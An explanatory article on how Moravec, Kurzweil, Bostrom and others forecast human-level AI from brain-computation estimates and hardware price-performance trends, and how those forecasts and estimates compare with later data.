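# Early forecasts of human-level AI based on computing power, and how they turned out

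## Who made these forecasts and how the method works

Between the 1970s and about 2010, a few researchers and writers used trends in computer hardware to predict when machines would match human intelligence. They estimated how much computation a human brain performs, measured how fast the price of computing was falling, and calculated when an affordable machine would compute as much as a brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did the most to develop the method, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it. Most of their dates for human-level AI fall between 2020 and 2050, so it is now becoming possible to check them.

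These predictions are compute-centric forecasts, which date human-level AI to the year when computers reach some estimated amount of computation. Judgment-based forecasts, such as surveys of AI researchers, instead give the overall impression of a person or panel, with no explicit model of the inputs. Human-level AI means AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though each forecaster worded the definition differently, and the differences are large enough to move a date by years.

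Alan Turing had made a similar argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), using memory instead of speed. He reported guesses for the brain's storage capacity from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits and leaned towards the low end. He expected that in about fifty years a computer with about 10^9 digits of storage would do well at a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil later used this game, now called the Turing test, to judge whether AI had reached human level.

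### The four steps

1. Estimate how many operations per second would suffice to do what a human brain does. This number is the brain estimate. Forecasters got it by counting neurons and synapses, or by scaling up from one well-understood piece of nervous tissue.
2. Measure how price-performance has grown, and assume that the growth continues. Price-performance is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, after inflation.
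3. Choose a budget, and find the year in which that budget buys the brain estimate. This year is the hardware date.
4. Add the time that the software still needs. The result is the AI date.

Steps 1 to 3 fit in one line of arithmetic:

hardware date = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ speed the budget buys in the starting year)

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose that in 2000 a $1,000 computer performs 10^9 operations per second, that the speed $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months, and that a forecaster estimates the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. The computer is too slow by a factor of a million, which is about 20 doublings, or 30 years, so $1,000 hardware would match the brain in 2030. If the software takes ten more years, human-level AI would arrive in 2040.

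A buyer with $1 million can afford a thousand of these computers, which saves ten doublings and brings the hardware date forward to 2015. A brain estimate a thousand times larger pushes the date back to 2045, and a doubling time of two years instead of 18 months moves it to 2040. Because the date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, an error of a factor of a thousand in that estimate shifts it by 15 years, while an error of only six months in the doubling time shifts it by ten. The method is therefore much more sensitive to errors in the trend than to errors in the brain estimate. The choice of budget affects the date as much as the brain estimate does.

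### The forecasters

Moravec came to the method through machine vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was hopelessly slow even at stereo vision, one small part of what a nervous system does. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, held that existing computers were fast enough and AI lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec tried to estimate the shortfall in computing power, and in 1974 he put the brain at about 10^12 operations per second, a million times the speed of the computers AI researchers then used. He gave the same factor in his essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, and thought electronics could close the gap in ten years.

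That early date assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, with a million of Intel's new single-chip computers wired together for a few billion dollars. No such project was started, and by the end of the 1970s Moravec was thinking of one supercomputer in about twenty years' time. By the mid-1980s he was thinking of a machine that costs about as much as a car or less. His estimate of the brain's computing power also rose, to 10^13 in the book *Mind Children* (1988) and to 10^14 a decade later. Making up for a hundredfold rise in the estimate takes fewer than seven doublings of computing power per dollar. The budget fell by a factor of more than a million, which takes about twenty doublings to make up for, so the smaller budget caused most of the delay in his hardware date.

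In *Mind Children*, Moravec expected $10 million supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and $1,000 personal computers to match them by 2030. In 2004 he recalled the second forecast slightly differently, as a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. He wrote in *The Universal Robot* that 10^13 operations per second equalled the speed of ten thousand Cray 2 machines, which were among the fastest supercomputers of their day.

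In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec raised the estimate to 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second. He no longer based his dates on supercomputers. The largest machines of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his figure, and he expected their successors to pass it in ten years, but he argued that nobody would use a $20 million machine to do what any person can do. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. His book *Robot* (1999) uses the same estimate. In *Power and Presence*, his summary of the book's third chapter, he argued that growth in computing power determines how quickly intelligent machines arrive.

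Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, gave the idea its best-known name, the "Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the word for the point at which a greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and older models of the future stop being useful. He wrote that he would be surprised if this came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast largely on the hardware trend but did not make his own estimate of the brain's computing power. He reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's view that computers would match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another suspected they fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Vinge also expected software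 development to be slow, with many false starts, so that thinking machines would arrive only after hardware had gone well past the brain.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, of Oxford University, laid out the steps most explicitly. He took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a lower bound on the brain's computing power and got an upper bound of 10^17 by counting every signal at every synapse. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, about six doublings short of the lower bound. Six doublings would take six years at 12 months each or nine years at 18 months, so supercomputers would reach the lower bound around 2004 or 2007. Bostrom gave 2004 to 2008 for the lower bound and 2015 to 2024 for the upper. He noted that the method doesn't need a precise estimate, because raising the upper bound tenfold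 would add only three to five years.

Those dates are for the best machines in the world, and Bostrom allowed up to ten more years for AI laboratories to get equivalent ones. He estimated the software date separately, making what he called a wild guess that neuroscience would need fifteen years to learn enough about the brain's principles. In his version, the fourth step runs alongside the others, and the AI date depends on whichever of hardware and software comes last. He argued that superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, could arrive in the first third of the century.

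Kurzweil used the same method with a steeper trend. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century and concluded that the growth rate was itself increasing. According to the publisher's description of his *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), computers would overtake the brain's capacity by 2020, "with human-level capabilities not far behind". In Edge's *The Singularity*, he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations per second, and conceded that people disputed the software side of the forecast far more than the hardware side.

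The research group AI Impacts reconstructs the argument of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with page references, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Kurzweil estimated the capacity of all living human brains at about 10^26 calculations per second, or roughly 10^16 each. He called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the study of the brain to supply the software in time for a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. His more famous date, 2045, is for the Singularity, when he expected a single year's production of computers to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

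Shane Legg, then a researcher at University College London's Gatsby Unit and soon afterwards a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, posted a yearly review of his predictions. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) expected supercomputers to reach about 10^18 operations per second by 2020. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AI back any longer and that the main question was now how to find the right algorithms. He thought 2025 the most likely year for "roughly human level AGI" (artificial general intelligence), with a mean of 2028 and a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. His post of 31 December 2011 left the mean and the most likely year unchanged. Legg did not estimate the brain's computing power, so his forecast, like Vinge's, rested only partly on hardware. The hardware trend made both men confident that human-level AI was near, but they chose the year by judgment.

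### The dates side by side

| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Hardware date | AI date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10^13 | before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 | about 2028, "human equivalence" |
| Vinge, 1993 | none | none of his own | 2005 to 2030, greater-than-human intelligence |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17 | 2004–2008 (low estimate) or 2015–2024 (high), fastest supercomputer | by about 2033, superintelligence |
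| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 2020s, for $1,000 | by about 2048, all human skills |
| Moravec, *Robot*, 1999 | 10^14 | about 2030, for $1,000 | 2040; machines surpass people by 2050 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | by 2020, for $1,000 | soon after 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, from AI Impacts | about 10^16 | about 2020, for $1,000 | end of the 2020s, Turing test |
| Legg, 2009 | none | none | most likely 2025, mean 2028 |

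Several entries need caution. The 2028 date for *Mind Children* comes from a description of the book carried by the Social Science Research Council, in which machines reach human equivalence "within forty years". Readers disagree about whether Moravec was predicting a human-level mind or only a computer powerful enough for one. His later dates for AI also vary, although his estimate of the brain's computing power stayed the same. They are 2040 in the book description of *Robot*, "another half century" in the 1998 paper, and 2050 in the subtitle of *Rise of the Robots*. Kurzweil's 2020 date in the 2005 row comes from a timeline in the German magazine Computerwoche, in which $1,000 buys 10^16 calculations per second that year and machine intelligence matches human intelligence around 2030. Bostrom's date is the end of the period in which he thought it worth arguing that superintelligence would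 arrive. In a 2008 postscript, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

Later accounts often confuse the date a forecast gives for sufficient computing power with the date it gives for human-level AI. The wiki chronology *Timeline of AI timelines* lists Moravec's 1988 prediction under 2010, which is his date for a $10 million supercomputer with enough raw speed. As a forecast of human-level AI, that date would be wrong by well over a decade, but Moravec did not predict human-level AI by 2010. The same mistake would attribute to Bostrom a prediction of human-level AI in 2004, although he guessed that the neuroscience would not be ready until 2012.

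### What the numbers count

Moravec measured computing power in instructions, Bostrom in "ops" and Kurzweil in "calculations", while people who work on AI today use FLOPs. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a kind of scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. An instruction is a looser unit. Moravec described it as a very basic task, such as adding two ten-digit numbers or storing the result in memory. Many instructions do no arithmetic, but a single instruction on a modern graphics chip can perform many FLOPs.

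Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had very different speed ratings for chess and for other tasks. It examined 200 million chess positions per second. An ordinary computer of the time needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess. For other tasks, its rating was a thousand MIPS. Moravec's brain estimate, like the chess rating, is the speed a general-purpose computer would need to do the same job, and it doesn't imply that neurons execute instructions. Instructions and FLOPs can be treated as equal if an error of about a factor of ten is acceptable. Such an error shifts the forecast date for sufficient hardware by three to five years, as Bostrom calculated.

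A more serious gap lies between running compute, the number of operations per second needed to operate a finished AI system, and training compute, the total number of operations used to produce the system by learning from examples. The brain estimate is a figure for running compute.

In 1998, Moravec distinguished between training a robot's program and running it. He expected large computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one inside a robot, to work through large sets of training examples, after which the maker would copy the result into any number of robots. If the robot's computer matched his estimate of the brain's computing power, the factory computer would perform 10^17 instructions per second, or about 3 × 10^24 in a year. But he based his hardware date only on the robot's computer. Bostrom's dates also leave out training, although he worried that the standard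 method for training neural networks slowed down badly as the networks grew.

Both quantities can also shrink as methods improve. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. The four steps leave it out because they treat the brain estimate as a fixed target. Bostrom came closest to including it. He thought that programmers who understood what a group of a thousand neurons does could replace the group with something that needed much less computation, lowering his requirement from 10^17 towards 10^14.

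## Estimating how much the brain computes

The brain estimates behind these forecasts run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Moravec got the low figures by scaling up from a piece of nervous tissue, and Kurzweil and Bostrom got the high ones by counting signals between neurons. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, added a check from physics by dividing the brain's energy supply by the energy a nerve impulse uses. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, still found figures across this range plausible.

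### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and roboticists had written programs that do similar work. It contains about 100 million neurons, and its output leaves through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres. Each fibre carries a signal about one small patch of the image, indicating whether the light there changes across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, an extract from his book *Robot*, went from there to the whole brain in four steps:

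1. The retina makes about a million edge or motion detections per image.
2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so one image takes 100 million instructions.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second. Matching it therefore takes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

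The first three steps rest on anatomy and Moravec's experience writing vision programs. The fourth assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain tissue does, on average, as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* repeats the calculation by weight, estimating 50,000 MIPS for a gram of rat brain and almost 100 million MIPS for the human brain. It calls the step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

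In *Mind Children*, Moravec started from the same 1,000 MIPS for the retina but estimated only 10^13 for the brain. (Carlsmith lists the 1988 figure as 10^14, which contradicts Moravec's own account.) The estimates differ only in step 4. Moravec explained in 2004 that he first scaled up by the number of neurons, then switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. Getting 10^13 by counting neurons requires the brain to have 10,000 times as many as the retina, or 10^12, which was the top of the range in textbooks of the time. A later count, which Carlsmith cites, found about 86 billion. With that number, the neuron method gives slightly less than 10^12 operations per second, less than a hundredth of what the volume method gives from the same measurement of the retina.

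Critics raised this at once, in a set of replies published by the same journal as Moravec's 1998 paper. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) asked mainly about software. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, criticized the retina calculation itself. He argued that Moravec should have compared neurons and that the estimate was therefore off by a factor of ten to a hundred. He wrote that the estimate might be too small, but by his own neuron ratio it would be too large.

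Sandberg also doubted that the retina is a fair sample of the brain. It is a thin, flat and highly optimized sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute much more. He instead treated the cortex as about 10^8 columns of neurons, each linked to 1% of the others. With 100 signals per second on each link, that makes 10^16 signals per second. At one instruction per signal, matching the brain would take 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

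Moravec conceded that the retina is atypical but defended the use of volume. He argued that evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, with the same materials and energy, so it should favour tissue that computes the most per unit of volume. One neuron with 10,000 synapses might compute as much as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. He also thought the estimate of 10^14 could be wrong in either direction. The retina has to be thin and transparent, which may have forced evolution to pack more computing into it than into other tissue, making the estimate too high. But evolution may have found better designs in the rest of the brain, which is free of that constraint, making the estimate too low.

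His method does have one advantage over counting signals. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, objected that neurons contain networks of protein tubes that might also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had measured what a whole patch of tissue achieves, which already includes every mechanism inside its cells. This holds as long as the retina does nothing important beyond detecting edges and motion. Carlsmith notes that some later neural-network models of retinal cells point to higher numbers, though he treats them as weak evidence.

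### The check against Deep Blue

Moravec tested his estimate against computer chess. Deep Blue, which narrowly beat Kasparov, probably the best player ever, had computing power for chess equivalent to 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, so he concluded that the match supported the retina calculation.

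The chess comparison supports the calculation only weakly, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. Moravec got the 1/30 by dividing Deep Blue's speed by the estimate he wanted to test. His 1988 estimate would have given an efficiency of about 1/3, and Bostrom's upper bound about 1/30,000. Nothing known about chess players rules out either number.

At most, Kasparov's match against Deep Blue counts against estimates below about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, since those would make his whole brain slower than the machine he nearly equalled. Even that conclusion assumes that nobody can play chess that well with far less computation than Deep Blue used. Deep Blue's builders did not try to copy human thought. The machine searched an average of fourteen half-moves ahead, and its MIPS rating measures the computing power used for that search, while Kasparov examined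 far fewer positions.

Moravec also checked his estimate using memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have long had roughly one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, so a computer with that much memory would run at about 100 million MIPS, which agrees with his estimate. But the ratio comes from what people want from computers. A machine with one megabyte per MIPS can run through its whole memory in about a second, which suits human users. Moravec himself pointed out that video processors have many more MIPS per megabyte and security cameras many fewer. The ratio therefore doesn't show how fast a brain must be.

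### Counting signals at synapses

Bostrom and Kurzweil multiplied three numbers: how many synapses the brain has, how many signals each one passes per second, and how many operations it takes to reproduce the effect of one signal. Carlsmith lists many such estimates. The table gives the inputs for four of them, including one by the physicist Max Tegmark.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second at each | Operations per signal | Product |
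|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998, upper bound | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 |

Bostrom started from 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each. He assumed that each synapse carries about 100 signals per second and that a signal contains about 5 bits, which he counted as 5 operations. The product is 2.5 × 10^17 operations per second, which he rounded down to 10^17. At the doubling times he used, the rounding makes the date for sufficient hardware one to two years earlier. He thought most of his inputs were too high, so he left out a finer treatment of timing, in steps of one millisecond instead of ten, that would have raised the total tenfold.

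The number of signals per second makes the largest difference, and estimates of it range from 1 to 200. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil gave neurons a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows at most 200 signals per second, and multiplied this by 10^14 connections to get about 10^16 per second. Real synapses usually signal much less often, and Carlsmith judged that many of the published estimates use average firing rates that are too high. With Merkle's ten signals per second, Kurzweil would have got 10^15, which is also Carlsmith's central value.

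Kurzweil didn't rely on this count alone. According to Carlsmith's notes on the 2005 book, he also scaled up from two working models of brain regions:

- Lloyd Watts and colleagues had reproduced the way the auditory system locates sounds, which led Kurzweil to about 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.
- Researchers at the University of Texas had simulated a region of the cerebellum with 10^4 neurons, using about 10^8 calculations per second. That is 10^4 per neuron, or 10^15 for a brain of 10^11 neurons.

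Both are lower than the 10^16 that he used for his forecast. The estimate from the sound model also agrees with Moravec's estimate from the retina, and in a 2005 postscript Bostrom cited a calculation based on early hearing as support for 10^14. But the retina and the first stages of hearing do fairly simple, well-understood processing, so this agreement is weak evidence about the parts of the brain that plan or use language.

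The estimates based on synapse counts also support one another less than their number suggests, because they all assume that reproducing one signal takes about one to five operations. They differ only in how many synapses they assume and how often a synapse is active. Carlsmith observes that if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. Estimates for small brains show how much the results of different methods can vary. Moravec rated a housefly, with 100,000 neurons, at about 100 MIPS, or 10^8 instructions per second. In *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience* (1993), the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski and the philosopher Patricia Churchland put a honeybee's brain at about 10 teraflops, or 10^13 FLOP/s, the same figure Moravec had given for a human in 1988. A bee's brain is larger than a fly's, but far less than 100,000 times larger.

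### Merkle's energy limit

Merkle looked for a limit that doesn't depend on how many synapses there are or how often they are active. A nerve impulse in an insulated fibre jumps between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart. At each jump, the membrane discharges and recharges like a small capacitor. Merkle used the membrane's capacitance (9 × 10^-13 farads) and the change in voltage (0.11 volts) to calculate that one jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules. The brain consumes about 25 watts, and Merkle allowed 10 of those for useful signalling. Dividing 10 watts by 5 × 10^-15 joules gives a maximum of 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

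To convert jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses, which textbooks didn't give. He inferred it from the speed of vision. People recognize an image in about 100 milliseconds, and a signal takes about a millisecond to cross a synapse, so it can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, which means it crosses at most one synapse per millimetre. The brain can therefore perform at most about 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. Merkle thought this estimate was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

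If Merkle was right, Bostrom's count is too high. Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses, each carrying 100 signals per second, give a total of 5 × 10^16, which is 25 times what Merkle's energy budget allows. Kurzweil's count is ten times the limit, about the largest error that Merkle thought likely.

Merkle's energy limit has two weak points. Its spacing of synapses is a guess from a single fact about vision, and it covers only the number of signals, not how many operations a computer needs to reproduce the effect of each one. At Bostrom's 5 operations per signal, the limit would put the brain at 10^16 operations per second. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil also gave an upper estimate that allowed 1,000 calculations per signal, to capture the complicated way a neuron's branches combine their inputs. With that allowance, the same limit would give 2 × 10^18 per second.

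Merkle also did his own retina calculation and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second, a range that reflects uncertainty about the number of neurons. From all three methods, he concluded that the brain's raw computing power is between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

### Reproducing the function or simulating the neurons

Much of the disagreement among estimates comes from whether they assume the computer has to simulate neurons or only reproduce what the brain does. A program that reproduces a function can use any method that gives the same output as the brain for the same input. An edge-detection program, for example, does this for a patch of retina without modelling any cells. A program that simulates neurons also has to copy the mechanism, so the computing power it needs depends on how much of the mechanism the programmer includes.

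Moravec estimated the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's function. His figure of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each of 10^11 neurons. He accepted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He assumed instead that very efficient programs would imitate what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

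Estimates based on simulating the brain rise with the level of detail and have no natural upper limit. Carlsmith reports a 2008 study in which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. A model that treats neurons as averaged populations would need about 10^15 FLOP/s, and one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules would need 10^43. Most participants at a workshop on the subject expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

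Bostrom used the Blue Brain project, which began in Switzerland in 2005, as a practical example. Its researchers planned to simulate a column of 10,000 detailed neurons on a computer that performs 2.28 × 10^13 FLOP/s. That is about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron, two million times what Moravec allowed. Bostrom extended this to the whole brain and got about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but with the 10^11 neurons he used elsewhere, the result should be 2 × 10^20.

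Bostrom saw a problem with using the lower estimate to forecast the first human-level AI. The reduction in computation he expected from replacing groups of a thousand neurons depends on knowing what each group does. Programmers know this for the retina but not for most of the cortex, and they might find out only by building a working brain simulation and studying it. In that case, Bostrom wrote, the reduction would come after human-level AI already existed. The first system would need something closer to 10^17 operations per second than to 10^14. His argument assumes that engineers get to AI by copying the brain. If they find another way to make a machine learn the same abilities, they don't need to know what each group of neurons does, and neither figure follows from his reasoning.

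### Carlsmith's review

Carlsmith spoke to more than 30 experts and compared four methods: modelling the brain's mechanisms, scaling up from a part whose function computers can reproduce, calculating physical limits on energy, and comparing how much information brains and computers move. He relied mostly on the first method. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and it is unclear how much computation fully replicating it would take.

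Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. The higher figure is close to a physical limit. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and Sandberg calculated in 2016 that the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 2 × 10^22 erasures per second. Carlsmith also cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who in 2019 compared several deep-learning systems for recognizing images, transcribing speech and translating with the share of the brain that does similar work. Drexler concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably sufficient.

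All the early forecasters' figures fall within Carlsmith's range. Moravec's 10^14 is a tenth of the central value, Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 is twenty times it, and Bostrom's upper bound is at the top of the range. This is only partly independent support for their figures, because Carlsmith drew on much of the same evidence, including counts of synapses and signals. He also warned that he isn't a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

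He asked how much computation would be enough, which is an easier question than how much is necessary. He compared it to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to make a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer. A program that works differently from the brain could therefore need much less than 10^15, and studying the brain would not reveal this.

Carlsmith's doubts about neuroscience apply to every estimate here. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated microprocessor, which engineers fully understand. They found interesting patterns in the data but could not work out how the chip processes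 information.

No AI system has yet confirmed any of these estimates. Confirming one would require a human-level system that runs on a known amount of computation. Such a system would show that this amount is enough, though a better program might need less. A system that falls short of human ability is much less informative. If its computer exceeds 10^14 operations per second, the brain estimate may be too low or the software may be inadequate, and the failure alone cannot show which.

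### What an error does to the date

In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), Bostrom kept his range of 10^14 to 10^17 and added that "the exact numbers don't matter much here". With a doubling time of two years, he expected the best supercomputers to reach even the high figure before 2019. He was right that the exact numbers didn't matter much for his purpose, which was only to show that sufficient hardware would exist well before 2050.

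A forecaster who wants to name a decade can't be. The ten doublings that make up for a thousandfold error take ten years at a 12-month doubling time and 25 years at a 30-month one:

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Delay if computing power doubles every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 15 years | 25 years |
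| 10,000 | 13 years | 20 years | 33 years |

Moravec and Bostrom expected computing power to double about every 12 to 24 months, so a thousandfold uncertainty about the brain's computation meant ten to twenty years of uncertainty in their forecasts. With a doubling time of 30 months, computing power takes 25 years to grow from Bostrom's lower bound to his upper bound. The bottom row of the table covers Carlsmith's full range, from 10^13 to 10^17.

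The forecasters' dates moved little when their brain estimates changed. Moravec raised his figure tenfold between *Mind Children* and *Robot* but gave about 2030 for a $1,000 machine both times, because by the late 1990s prices were falling faster than he had expected. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate was 200 times Moravec's, which should have put his date at least seven years later even if computing power doubled every year. He gave 2020, earlier than Moravec, because he expected the growth of computing power to keep accelerating.

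## Extending the trend in computing power

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted how much computing speed a private buyer could get for a few thousand dollars, while Bostrom and Legg predicted the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer. Bostrom's dates were right, and Legg's first date was about 18 months too early. Moravec's prediction for home computers came true on time, if a graphics card counts as a computer. In 2019, the budget Kurzweil had assumed bought about 1/300 of the speed he expected.

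### Moravec's curve

Moravec collected the speeds and prices of calculating machines back to 1900 and plotted how many MIPS $1,000 bought in each year. His curve bent upwards on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Calculating speed rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940, and the computation available at a given cost rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. By his account, capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s.

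In 1998, Moravec put the computers available to individual AI researchers at 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings:

| Doubling time | Years needed | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17.6 | 2016 |
| 18 months | 26.4 | 2024 |
| 24 months | 35.2 | 2033 |

Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS "before 2030". Extending the 12-month doubling he had just reported would have given a date of 2016, while his date requires a doubling only every 22 months. He also expected chips with more than 100,000 MIPS within about ten years, which left some twenty years for the last thousandfold increase, or about two years per doubling. So although he saw signs in the curve of even faster growth to come, his forecast didn't depend on it.

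Moravec spent much of his 1998 paper answering the objection that chips would soon reach physical limits. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, experienced engineers wrote that progress would soon end, but it sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996, as details approached 0.1 micrometres and the cost of a new factory approached a billion dollars. Moravec replied that laboratories already had successors to the ordinary transistor, such as switches that work by quantum interference and improve as they shrink. He expected manufacturers to develop them once they had a financial reason to.

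### Kurzweil's steeper curve

Kurzweil extended the same kind of graph more aggressively. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said a mobile phone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful than the IBM computer he had shared as a student at MIT. That was a billionfold gain in computation per dollar, and he expected another in the next 25 years. A billionfold gain is 30 doublings, so the doubling time would have to fall from about 16 months over the previous forty years to ten months.

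He thought growth in computing power would outlast the silicon chip because, by his count, four earlier technologies had also produced exponential growth. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two, described only the fifth.

Kurzweil's best-known hardware prediction is for 2019, and accounts of it disagree about the price. The blog Future and Cosmos (2019) quotes page 203 of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as predicting that a $4,000 device, in 1999 dollars, would roughly equal the brain at 20 million billion calculations per second. Elsewhere in the book, Kurzweil expects a $1,000 personal computer to match the brain around 2020. The website AGIRecord quotes the 2019 prediction with the $1,000 price. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *'Human' machines*, gave $1,000 and a date between 2020 and 2025, and misprinted the brain's speed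 as 20 billion, a millionth of Kurzweil's number. The $4,000 version is the fairer test because it comes with a page number and is easier to meet.

Kurzweil's forecast for a $4,000 computer required 5 × 10^15 calculations per second for each $1,000. That is ten million times Moravec's figure of 500 MIPS for 1998, or 23 doublings in 21 years. Computing power would have had to double every 11 months, slightly faster than the fastest rate Moravec had seen.

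### How fast prices fell

The rapid growth of the 1990s didn't last. AI Impacts estimated in *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, doubling every 14 months. Over the most recent six to eight years, it had grown at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, doubling every three to five years. The group's long-run data can't independently confirm Moravec's curve, because it uses a series by the economist William Nordhaus, who took much of his data from *Mind Children*.

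Katja Grace of AI Impacts looked for better data on the slowdown, and the best she found were the theoretical speeds of graphics chips and a collection of benchmark results from the company Passmark. Grace (2017) reported that, on these measures, the time it took for the price of computing to fall tenfold had grown from about four years to about twelve. She was unsure how well the new data fit with the old, since the new prices were often much lower than expected from the earlier trend.

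The largest study of the period covers graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple sums at the same time. The research group Epoch AI collected speeds and prices for 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It doubled every 2.07 years for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used, and every 2.95 years for the GPUs with the most speed per dollar in each month. Epoch concluded that the true figure was about 2.5 years and that a doubling time under two years or over three was implausible.

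Some other estimates fall outside that range, mainly because they measure different kinds of arithmetic. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimates that a tenfold fall in price takes 17 years for calculations with 32-bit numbers, ten years with 16-bit numbers, and only five years for 16-bit "fused multiply-add", in which the chip multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch found no significant difference between its own 16-bit and 32-bit trends. It suspected that the shorter AI Impacts figure came from fitting a line to just nine data points, which is too few for much confidence.

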